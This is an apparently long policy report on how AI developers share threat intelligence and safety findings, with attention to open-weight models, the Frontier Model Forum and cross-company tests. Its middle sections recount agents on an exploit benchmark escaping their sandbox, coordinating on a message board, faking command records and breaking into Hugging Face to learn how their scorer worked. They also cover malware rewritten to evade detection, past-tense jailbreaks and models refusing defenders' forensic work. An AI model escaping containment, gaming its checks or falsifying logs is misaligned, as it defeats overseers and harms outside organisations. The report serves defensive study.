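Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how the company handles misuse. Anthropic finds suspicious activity through automated detection, its enforcement staff, tips from partners, and public sources. Investigators then work out what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who they were. The company bans the accounts, uses the findings to improve its classifiers and policies, and shares some of them with governments, partners and the public.

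Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They include cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, work on conventional weapons, and distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

In one case, an espionage group with at least one Russian-speaking operator used Claude against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group's AI agents tested its malware against security products and rewrote it until none of them flagged it. People intervened mainly to adjust the agents' instructions. A security company examining victims' computers might find several versions of the malware, but Anthropic could see how the group was producing them.

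Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, so they cannot show how common a method is. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) counts the methods used by 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches each account's behaviour to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques from the non-profit MITRE. About 69% of the accounts had used Claude to develop tools such as malware. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) had used it for lateral movement, which means moving from one compromised computer to others on the same network.

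Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score out of 100, which adds up the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible damage. Multiplying these instead would give zero whenever one was missing, so someone who had built working malware but had no known victim would appear harmless. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

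The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of the rise, and the sample includes only accounts with enough recorded detail to classify. One group, whose espionage campaign Anthropic had disclosed in November 2025, received the maximum score of 100. It used 30 techniques, fewer than some low-risk accounts did, but it had built software around Claude that let the model carry out successive stages of an attack with little human help, an approach that has no entry in ATT&CK.

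### What an open-weight developer can take from the reports

| Published by Anthropic | Use before releasing weights | Use after release |
|---|---|---|
| Techniques, listed by ATT&CK number | Choose test tasks and write examples for refusal training | Write monitoring rules for its own API and for hosts |
| Account of malware that agents rewrote until nothing detected it | Test whether a modified model can run the whole cycle | Warn defenders who rely on fixed malware signatures |
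| Names of public attack frameworks, such as PentAGI | Run worst-case evaluations with the same software | Repeat the tests as the frameworks improve |
| Names and traces of malware | Little | Hosts and defenders can search their records |
| Risk scale | Decide which abilities to test first | Rank cases on its own service |

The information about attack frameworks may be the most useful to Moonshot or Z.AI. A developer that tested its model only with single requests would miss how the November 2025 group chained steps together, which made the group dangerous.

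The main weakness of public reports is delay. Anthropic's September report came out nine months after the company stopped one of the cases it describes, in December 2025. By AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag in cyber skills, one as capable as the misused version of Claude could have been available by then. Anthropic shares some findings with partners sooner, but Moonshot is unlikely to be one of them. In the September report, Anthropic accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of copying Claude, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

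### Why little information comes back

An open-weight developer can see how many times people downloaded a file, but not what they did with it. The developer therefore cannot detect a pattern of abuse, trace a harmful output to a user or find out whether a new safeguard changed anyone's behaviour.

Modified copies make misuse even harder to track. Tse and colleagues distinguish several levels of attacker, from ordinary users who rely on published jailbreaks to organisations with resources comparable to a developer's. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and upload the result for people who could not have done it themselves. Download platforms do not reliably carry over the original's restrictions on use to the new version, which may also have a different name. A developer that searched only for its own model's name would miss renamed copies.

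Hosting companies can see what their own customers do, unless, like Amazon with Ergo, they choose not to keep prompts. An attacker can also split the work among several hosts or run the incriminating part on a private machine, so that each host would see only a fragment that might look harmless.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) gives a rare account of misuse that an API developer could not observe directly. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister, and the model refused. The user also asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. The reports described a much larger effort, with at least hundreds of staff, that used locally run AI models, especially Chinese models. OpenAI learned of this effort only because the user entered the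 reports into ChatGPT, and the developers of the local models would have had no record of it.

### Substitutes for direct monitoring

Abuse of comparable API-served models, the proxy that Tse and colleagues propose, is the most informative substitute because it comes from real attackers. However, it is biased towards attackers who are willing to use a monitored service. Suppose that 900 fraudsters and 100 network intruders misuse AI, and that 90% of the fraudsters but only 20% of the intruders use an API. An API developer that detected every misuser on its service would see 810 fraudsters and 20 intruders, so intruders would make up 2.4% of its cases although they are 10% of all misusers. API records are therefore better for finding methods to test than for estimating how common each kind of misuse is among people who run models privately.

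A developer can also watch download platforms for modified versions of its model and test them. This would show how soon after release people removed the safeguards, how much dangerous ability the modified versions retained, and how often people downloaded them. It would not show why people wanted them, and many may just be tired of unnecessary refusals. It could also miss models that attackers modify privately, since they have no need to upload them.

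Lineage tracing uses watermarks or a comparison of weights to identify the model that a suspicious model came from. Some researchers have proposed a searchable atlas of public models and their descendants. Tse and colleagues caution that people can defeat these methods with some effort. Tracing also requires a copy of the model or enough of its output, so it is most useful after an investigator has found something suspicious.

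All of these methods miss most private use, so an open-weight developer should not treat a lack of reports as evidence that misuse is rare.

### Limits set by privacy and attribution

API developers have good reasons not to share their raw records. The operators of one romance scam that OpenAI investigated used ChatGPT to write reports identifying each victim and estimating how much more money they could extract. Sharing those conversations would have revealed the victims' personal details to another company. OpenAI published a redacted excerpt, and Guru and colleagues anonymised the 832 accounts, so other developers can learn the methods without seeing any personal details.

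Privacy is also a legitimate reason to choose open weights. A hospital may run a model locally because it must not send patients' data elsewhere. If an open-weight developer required every copy of its model to report how it was used, such users would lose that privacy, and attackers would disable the reporting anyway.

Lists of banned users would be riskier to share than descriptions of methods, because investigators are often unsure who was behind an account. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic have each made reasonable but unproven judgements about who was responsible. OpenAI judged that one set of accounts probably came from China because the users wrote in simplified Chinese, were active mostly during mainland business hours and hid their locations. Anthropic says its evidence on the espionage group is consistent with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state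 hacking operation.

The person using an account may not be its owner. In another case in Anthropic's September report, criminals stole an AI access key from a company's software supplier and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. If Anthropic had circulated the account holder's name as that of an attacker, it would have accused a victim. An attack's sophistication doesn't reliably show who was behind it either, since AI now lets individuals run operations that used to need a skilled team. But a developer preparing a model for release usually needs to know how an attack worked more than who carried it out.

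### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, whose site distributes many open-weight models. Hugging Face and the developers of API-served models then had to share information, and they did so slowly.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous AI system had used a malicious dataset to run code on the company's servers. The system then collected credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion, and the company found no tampering with its public models. The company did not know whether the attacker had used a jailbroken API-served model or an open-weight one. A later account, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), said that the agents had opened five customer datasets, whose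 names suggested a connection with cybersecurity tests.

Hugging Face wanted AI models to help reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 actions. It first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. The requests contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours work that would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials inside the company.

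GLM-5.2 had refused none of the cyberattack tasks in SaferAI's test, and this lack of refusals also made it useful to a defender. Nvidia cited the episode when it launched an alliance for open security tools with 36 other companies, according to SAN's *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn't invited*. Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on API-served models, and it sent feedback to the providers. Records of legitimate requests that were blocked help API developers see where their filters obstruct defenders.

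#### How OpenAI found out

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. The company had been running them on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software vulnerabilities, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but they reached it through Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages. A later OpenAI technical report gives the sequence of events.

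| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the companies knew |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through Artifactory, and others used exposed Hugging Face access tokens | An OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | An alert led OpenAI staff to agents using Artifactory as a message board | Staff decided that the test could continue |
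| 5–7 July | OpenAI found that Artifactory was compromised, took it offline, reported a flaw to its maker, JFrog, and resumed testing | Security leaders did not recognise the significance of the message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face detected an intruder but did not know the source |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data | OpenAI had not connected its agents with the attack |
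| 19 July | An alert revealed unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems | OpenAI saw no link with Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face compared credentials | They realised that they were probably investigating the same incident |

The match depended on a few small pieces of evidence. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Its investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside storage account.

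The companies could make this match because OpenAI had records of what its agents did. If someone had run the same attack on a private copy of an open-weight model, Hugging Face would have had its own evidence, but no developer would have had records to compare with it. Lineage tracing could have helped only if the attacker had left a copy of the model behind.

#### What the outside investigation added

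OpenAI then let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked, whereas OpenAI's first announcement had said that they wanted the test's solutions.

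Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They had already worked out how to generate the secret codes that counted as correct answers, but believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this. Their motive matters for prevention, because hiding the answers more carefully would not have stopped agents that could already generate them.

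Developers of open-weight models can use these findings in their own testing. OpenAI reports that its models have never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Removing impossible tasks, or giving agents an acceptable way to report them, might reduce the pressure to cheat. Wijk and colleagues also found that about 7% of the transcripts contained faked records, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The fakes they saw were small trials, but developers should still keep logs that agents cannot alter.

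OpenAI also found in preliminary tests that the instructions and software surrounding its models in commercial products reduced attacks on systems outside the assigned task by a factor of more than 100. This finding is harder to apply to open-weight models because these safeguards, like filters, would protect a downloaded model only if the person running it chose to use them.

The investigation covered only dates set by OpenAI, which excluded the warning signs in May and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's response, could not run the main model themselves and relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges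 independent root cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones more deeply, ideally with independent researchers doing or at least reviewing the work.

#### What earlier contact could have changed

A better channel between OpenAI and Hugging Face would have done little in May or June, because OpenAI did not yet understand what it had seen. Its staff had enough evidence to stop the tests on 27 June and again on 5 July, and stopping them would probably have prevented the attack without OpenAI having to tell anyone outside the company. OpenAI did report the Artifactory flaw to JFrog within a day of discovering the compromise, but that report dealt with a software flaw, and the agents soon found another way out.

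A warning about agents using exposed access tokens might have helped somewhat, because Hugging Face could have cancelled those tokens and searched its site for others. On 10 July, the agents found 14 more credentials in a public Hugging Face dataset, and they used such credentials in the attack. Losing them would have slowed the agents, although they might have found more elsewhere. The warning could not have covered the flaws in Hugging Face's dataset software, because the agents had not yet discovered them.

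If Hugging Face's staff had found the Artifactory address during the attack and recognised whose it was, a call to the right person at OpenAI could have led the company to shut down the agents. Hugging Face had already stopped the attack by 17 July, when OpenAI got in touch, but if the two companies had compared evidence that day, they could still have identified the source three days sooner. OpenAI would then probably have stopped the tests before 19 July, when agents gained control of part of its own research systems, some of them using secret keys left over from the earlier activity.

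Hugging Face could also have met fewer refusals if it had been in contact with API developers before the incident. Anthropic and OpenAI run programmes that give approved defenders fuller access to their models' cyber abilities, but OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme only after the attack. Even with approval, Hugging Face would have had to send attack data and live credentials to another company's servers, so it would still have had good reason to keep an open-weight model ready.

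## Private sharing: the Frontier Model Forum and cross-company tests

Companies can compare evidence sooner than OpenAI and Hugging Face did if they already know whom to call and what they may share. Six companies have had such an arrangement through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) since March 2025. Two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, have also tested each other's models directly, which can reveal flaws that neither company would have known to report.

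### The agreement of March 2025

The members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six signed a voluntary agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and capabilities unique to frontier AI, according to the FMF's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The FMF had spent about a year working out with its members' experts and lawyers what they could share and what legal protection they would need. Only members could take part in the agreement, which focuses on dangers to national security and public safety, especially advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

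Whatever a company shares has to belong to one of three categories:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data, that weaken a model's safety or security
- threats, meaning attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it, including who might be responsible and by what signs others could recognise them
- capabilities of concern, such as skill in cyberattacks or weapons work, or an ability to act autonomously, that could lead to large-scale harm

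The category of threats covers attacks on models, so it is narrower than the threat intelligence that Anthropic and OpenAI publish, which mostly describes people using a model to attack someone else. The romance scammers OpenAI found on ChatGPT, for instance, don't clearly belong in any category. The FMF may read its remit more broadly, since its preliminary briefings for members covered OpenAI's threat intelligence reports as well as several jailbreaks that Anthropic had published.

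### What recipients may do with the information

The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, sets out the only nine purposes for which a company may use information it receives. At least four of the Forum's six members also release open-weight models, so it matters which of these uses can help people who run downloaded copies.

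| Permitted use | What a company may do | Can it help with downloaded copies? |
|---|---|---|
| Threat detection | Improve detection systems and build profiles of attackers | Hardly |
| Safe development | Change how it trains models, for example with synthetic data that closes a known safety gap | Yes, if the information arrives before release |
| Incident response | Prepare countermeasures to particular threats | Hardly |
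| Model evaluations | Improve benchmarks and red-teaming | Yes, by informing the decision to release |
| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known attacks | Only through defences in the weights |
| Safety research | Study safety and support independent evaluations | Indirectly |
| Safety guidance | Write internal policies and compliance procedures | Indirectly |
| Monitoring | Detect misuse, odd behaviour and unauthorised access | Hardly |
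| Vulnerability assessments | Find and repair weaknesses in its own systems | Only before release |

For open-weight models, the permission to change training is probably the most valuable. If Anthropic reported a new jailbreak, Meta could train the next version of Muse Spark Open to refuse it. Everyone who downloaded that version would have the protection, including people with no connection to the FMF, although a determined user could still train it away.

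The limits on use would be hard to enforce. Suppose Google tells the other members that a training method made a model much better at finding software flaws. The limits would let them use this to design tests, but their engineers would still know the method when they went back to building more capable models. Google would therefore probably leave out the method, and the warning might then be too vague for anyone to test.

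The FMF describes legal and technical systems that allow confidential exchange while protecting intellectual property and complying with antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. It has not explained how these systems work. Its overview page, *FMF Information Sharing*, links to the 2025 announcement and two later documents, but none of them contains the agreement itself. Outsiders therefore don't know how long a member may wait before sharing a flaw, or what happens to a member that breaks the rules on using shared information. They also don't know whether a member can pass a warning on to the hosts that run its open-weight models. If it can't, some of the information won't reach these hosts, the only companies able to add a filter to a model that is already public.

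### What the members have exchanged

By February 2026, members had shared security vulnerabilities, repositories of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The FMF had also used the agreement to develop guidance and evaluation datasets for dual-use prompts. These are requests that either a researcher or an attacker could make, such as a question about a pathogen or a piece of malware.

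Such datasets could also be useful to developers outside the six members. The API-served models that refused to help Hugging Face with its investigation had trouble with this kind of request, and an open-weight developer could use the same prompts to check whether its model refuses too much or too little. The FMF wants to share some tools with the wider field that are too sensitive to publish, but it has not said who would qualify to receive them.

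In May, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) reported that the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". Neither the February update nor the May brief gives the number of reports shared, identifies a safeguard that a company changed, or measures an effect. The number of reports alone would be a poor measure of improvement. Suppose Anthropic shares 200 jailbreaks with Google. If Google already knew 150 of them, 20 of the rest work on Gemini, and Google fixes 15, then only 15 of the 200 have improved a model. The FMF could publish the number of fixes as a total for all members without revealing whose models had the flaws.

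FAR.AI's tests offer some outside evidence. In July 2026, sixteen months after the agreement, public techniques still produced universal jailbreaks on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro but none on the models FAR.AI tested from Anthropic and OpenAI. Google may have known about these techniques and decided that blocking them would cause too many refusals of harmless requests. Either way, the agreement had not brought its members' defences to a similar level.

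Membership also does not ensure that two companies will settle a finding between themselves. Amazon and Anthropic had both signed the agreement more than a year before Amazon's report on Fable 5 reached the US government and led to the June 2026 shutdown.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

The FMF distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is an ongoing, usually voluntary exchange that helps companies prevent harm. Incident reporting means formally notifying an authority after a particular event, usually because the law requires it. Incident response is the urgent work of containing the damage and recovering from it.

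| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | All the time | After an incident, within a set period | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
| Direction | Among all participants | Usually from a company to an authority | Depends on the incident |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containment and repair |
| Who | Developers, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | The company's own teams and those affected |
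| Possible example from the Hugging Face case | A warning in May about agents using exposed access tokens | A notice to a government about the July break-in | Comparing credentials and stopping the agents |

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) runs only the first of these. It takes no part in mandatory reporting, according to *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), its slides for a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

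The distinction matters because each activity depends on different incentives. Companies will say less in a voluntary exchange if they fear penalties, lawsuits or commercial harm. The FMF therefore warns against rules that would give companies a duty to report simply because they joined an exchange. It also thinks near misses and weak warning signs generally belong in voluntary channels, because regulators who receive too many minor reports may overlook serious ones.

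These are sensible concerns, but the FMF's members are also the companies that would have to file the reports, and they would benefit from a high threshold. The message board that OpenAI's staff found in June 2026 shows the difficulty, because it could have passed for a minor anomaly at the time, and OpenAI let the tests continue. Under a purely voluntary system, a company that misjudges a warning this way has no reason to tell anyone. One way to protect both channels would be a rule that sharing information with competitors neither creates nor fulfils a duty to report.

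Developers of open-weight models rely more on information sharing because they depend on others to contain an incident. The FMF recommends that companies prepare response plans and build relationships with outside specialists in advance. An open-weight developer's plan should include current contacts at the main hosts and download sites.

### Who is outside

The agreement already connects some open-weight and API-served development, because members such as Google and Meta do both. But Moonshot, Z.AI, DeepSeek, Mistral, Thinking Machines and Nvidia, whose leading models have open weights, are not members. Neither is SpaceXAI, whose Grok 4.5 had the most universal jailbreaks in FAR.AI's tests.

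The FMF's summary of its membership rules, in the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, does not exclude open-weight developers as such. Members need a clear ability to develop and deploy frontier systems at scale, a proven commitment to safety and security, and a willingness to contribute to the FMF's mission. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model, for membership purposes, by comparing performance on ordinary benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind the best API-served models when Moonshot released it, so it should at least be a serious candidate on performance. The requirement for a "proven commitment" to safety leaves the FMF more room for judgement. Open-weight developers that have published few safety evaluations would struggle to show this commitment, even though they might gain the most from joining.

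In February 2026 the FMF announced that it intended to pilot voluntary sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. In May it was still "working to expand" the arrangement. It has not named a participant or announced that the pilot has begun, so the agreement still appears to be limited to the original six.

Chinese developers may be the hardest to include for political reasons. Members also use the FMF to share ways of detecting Chinese competitors that copy their models through distillation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). They are unlikely to share their jailbreak collections with those competitors. Mistral or Thinking Machines would be an easier first partner, and a pilot with either would show whether the agreement works for a company that relies mainly on open release.

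Hugging Face was outside the agreement too. Even if OpenAI had understood in May 2026 what its agents were doing with the exposed tokens, a warning through a members-only channel would have gone to five other developers but not to Hugging Face, the company that could cancel the tokens. Some of the people who most need a warning run download sites or hosting services and may never build a frontier model. The FMF could admit them to a narrower exchange about threats without sharing everything the developers tell each other about dangerous capabilities.

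### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

Under the FMF agreement, companies share what they have already found, while in cross-company tests each company applies its own methods to a competitor's models. In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran some of their internal safety tests on each other's public models, and both published the results on 27 August.

Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both used the public API, but each gave the other access that ordinary customers don't get by relaxing some of the filters around its models that would have interrupted the tests. They also exchanged results before publication to reduce the risk of serious misunderstandings.

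#### What Anthropic found

In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report testing OpenAI's models, mainly for harmful tendencies such as helping with misuse, flattering users or evading oversight. In the largest test, a version of Claude Opus 4 that did not refuse requests acted as an automated auditor. It invented situations and played the user in long conversations with the model being tested, and Claude then scored the conversations. The misuse scores combined about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns with 250 longer ones.

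Bowman and colleagues found no severely misaligned models from either company. But GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with clearly harmful requests when their instructions encouraged it, and in most of these cases a direct request was enough. The reasoning model o3 was more careful, but it wrongly refused in about 4% of these extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user.

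The ranking depended partly on the method. A second auditor chose its own approaches in 50 investigations of each model, and in those tests o3 was no safer than the Claude 4 models. If Anthropic had used only one of these auditors, it could have misled OpenAI about o3.

#### What OpenAI found

OpenAI (2025) tested whether Anthropic's Claude would prioritise instructions correctly, resist jailbreaks, invent facts or behave deceptively. Claude did slightly better than OpenAI's own o3 when a user's request conflicted with instructions from the company running the service. On factual questions without web access, Claude refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered far more often and made more mistakes. OpenAI also ran 13 scenarios testing for deception, 100 times each per model, and found almost no difference between the two companies' models.

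The jailbreak test used 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways. Claude scored somewhat below o3 and o4-mini, but OpenAI's researchers read the answers and concluded that most of the gap came from mistakes by the automated grader. The grader identified blunt refusals correctly but sometimes marked an answer as harmful when Claude had steered the request towards something safe. Claude did fail in some cases, especially when the attacker asked in the past tense how people used to do something harmful.

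Another developer can reuse both findings without access to either company's models. Moonshot could add past-tense questions to its tests of Kimi in an afternoon. It should also check any borrowed grader against answers from its own model, because a grader developed on one company's refusals may penalise another's style.

#### How far the results go

Neither company attempted an exact comparison. Anthropic's test software was designed for models that use tools the way Claude does, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6% of all conversations. Bowman and colleagues could not use tests that required OpenAI's models to reveal their private reasoning, and they left out o3-pro because it did not work with their software. OpenAI had developed almost all its deception scenarios against its own smaller reasoning models, so the scenarios may have missed weaknesses particular to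 Claude.

The more serious limitation for safety was that the tests came too late to delay a release. Customers were already using every model in the exercise, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before the results came out. The findings could still influence later models. Both companies said they had learned from the exercise, but neither attributed a specific change in its models to the other's findings.

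Researchers at both companies hoped to extend the tests to future models and other developers, according to AI News' *OpenAI and Anthropic share models for joint AI safety testing*. But Bowman and colleagues expected closely coordinated tests to remain a small part of Anthropic's work, because they take a lot of organising and require testers to learn an unfamiliar system. They thought publishing test materials would reach more developers, and Anthropic was already releasing some of its own. Open-weight developers would benefit more from published materials than from another exercise between two API developers, since they could run the tests themselves before publishing their weights.

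### The contract of 2026

On 21 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had come close to a new agreement before OpenAI's security incidents that summer. According to the Korean broadcaster SBS's summary of that report, *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, lawyers had worked on a binding contract earlier in the year. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercially available models to look for weaknesses and hidden risks, and would have agreed not to retain the other's data.

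Accounts of the outcome differ. Mint described the negotiations as still under way. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, repeated a podcast's statement that the companies had abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. SBS quoted a source who did not know whether the companies had concluded the deal before the July break-in, and both companies declined to comment. The original report places the talks in the past, so Mint's version is probably wrong, but there is no firm evidence that the deal collapsed or took effect.

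The ban on retaining data could prevent OpenAI from using Claude's answers to train a competing model and Anthropic from training Claude to pass OpenAI's test questions. But a tester that deletes everything cannot easily prove what it found or repeat the same test after a fix. The companies could leave the full record with an independent organisation and keep only the scores and a description of each flaw.

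Ehsan suggests several reasons why such a deal might fail. A tester would learn where a rival's model breaks and could use its access to distill the model. A written warning from a competitor could become evidence against a company that released the model anyway. The tested company faces these disadvantages immediately, while the safety benefits are spread across the public. Ehsan concludes that testing will have to become compulsory, because the first company to volunteer would create a record of known risks that its competitors could avoid. This is plausible, but it is Ehsan's own analysis and does not explain what happened between these two companies. They had already accepted some of the same risks in 2025, when they published failures in each other's models.

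In September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three are planning a standards body. Aidan Gomez, who heads the AI developer Cohere, objected that the leading companies' calls for stricter safety could let them set the rules for everyone else, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). The same objection would apply to tests that only the largest API developers perform on each other.

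### Who may test whom

Developers don't need a contract with Moonshot to test Kimi K3 once its weights are public. OpenAI could test three competitors' open-weight models for its gpt-oss study without asking anyone, but the only closed model in the comparison was its own.

Testing a competitor's API-served model depends on that competitor's terms. In late July 2025, about a month before the joint results appeared, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to build a competing product, train a competing model or reverse engineer the service, according to TechRepublic's *Claude API Controversy*. OpenAI had connected Claude to internal tools and compared it with OpenAI's own models on coding, writing and safety-related requests, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*.

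Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation* reports that OpenAI called such comparisons standard practice and pointed out that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. Anthropic promised to keep access open for benchmarking and safety evaluations. But a test of how Claude handles dangerous coding requests, which helps a competitor improve its safeguards, may also help it build a better coding model. Under ordinary terms of service, the company that owns the model decides whether the tester is doing safety work or developing a competing product.

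| | Ordinary API account | The 2025 exercise | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Provider's terms | Agreement between the companies | Licence |
| Filters around the model | On | Partly relaxed | None unless the tester adds them |
| Changing the weights | Only if the provider offers fine-tuning | Not part of the exercise | Possible |
| Repeating the test later | Provider may have changed the model | Provider may have changed the model | Same file |
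| Can the developer see the test questions? | Usually | Usually | No, if the tester runs the model privately |

Outside groups may have a licence to download an open-weight model, but few have enough hardware to run or retrain one as large as Kimi K3. The others may have to rent access from a host and accept its terms and filters. Computing power is a much smaller obstacle for Google or Anthropic, so the companies best able to study open-weight models are often those that give outsiders the least access to their own.

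#### Testing before release

API-served and open-weight models differ little before release, when only the developer has the weights. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, has proposed that companies give competitors access to each new model at this stage. The competitors would run their own tests, including for deception and help with biological or nuclear weapons. They could then publicise any problem that the developer left uncorrected, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *les IA les plus avancées cherchent "à échapper à leurs contraintes"* (2026). Musk would have governments intervene only if a company ignored serious warnings.

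Elon Musk's plan for large AI companies to test models would cover SpaceXAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four Chinese companies, according to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*. Musk said in September that competing laboratories had not accepted the plan, and conceded that nobody could impose it on China.

If nine companies each tested the other eight's models, they would run 9 × 8 = 72 tests each time they all released a new model. They would need 36 agreements if each pair signed its own. If the four Chinese companies published their weights, other developers could run the 4 × 8 = 32 tests of those companies' models after release without permission, but the other 40 tests would still require it. A single agreement among all nine would be much simpler, and the FMF's agreement could serve as a starting point, although testing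 a competitor's unreleased model is a much larger step than sending it a list of jailbreaks.

Musk's plan, like early warnings in general, would be most valuable for open-weight models. Z.AI held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks, which would have been long enough for several companies to run their existing tests, and it could have given them temporary API access without handing over the weights. The threat of publicity is also more useful before release, because publicity afterwards may just tell attackers what to try.

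Competitors would also have a motive to exaggerate a flaw to delay a rival's launch, so an independent tester should confirm any warning before it becomes public. Even without such a scheme, API developers that already test downloaded models could send the results to those models' developers before publishing them, as Anthropic and OpenAI did for each other in 2025. This would not require access to private systems, and Moonshot or Z.AI could use the results when training its next model.

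## Public sharing: open tools, alliances and published guidance

A developer outside the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) can use what its competitors publish. Public sharing needs no contract between rivals, and it reaches the hosts and download sites that a members-only exchange leaves out. It also reaches attackers, so companies withhold details they might tell a trusted partner. Most of what they have published for common use is software for testing and protecting AI systems, along with advice on how to release a model.

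### Open safety tools and their gaps

In November 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University held the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety in San Francisco, with more than 45 participants. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), who came from universities, non-profits and companies including Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral, wrote up the results in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*.

A business that uses a model through an API usually gets some filters with it. A business that runs an open-weight model has to find its own filters, make them work together and keep them up to date. Many of the available tools duplicate one another or are incompatible, which makes this work slower and more expensive.

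François and colleagues list tools for each stage of work after pretraining, from collecting data to monitoring a finished product, and identify gaps. Some of the most serious are in child safety. Existing filters mostly compare each image's digital fingerprint with a database of known abuse material, so they miss new images, including those made by AI. Some of these databases are open only to approved users. There was no open benchmark for testing models specifically on child safety, and laws against possessing the material make it hard for researchers to share test data.

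There are many tools for other harmful content, but their coverage is uneven. Filters mostly handle English text in chatbots, and most tests use a single question, though a real user might steer the model toward harmful output over a long conversation. Researchers also categorize harms differently from one another, so anyone who combines two datasets may have to relabel them. Few tools monitor a model once people are using it.

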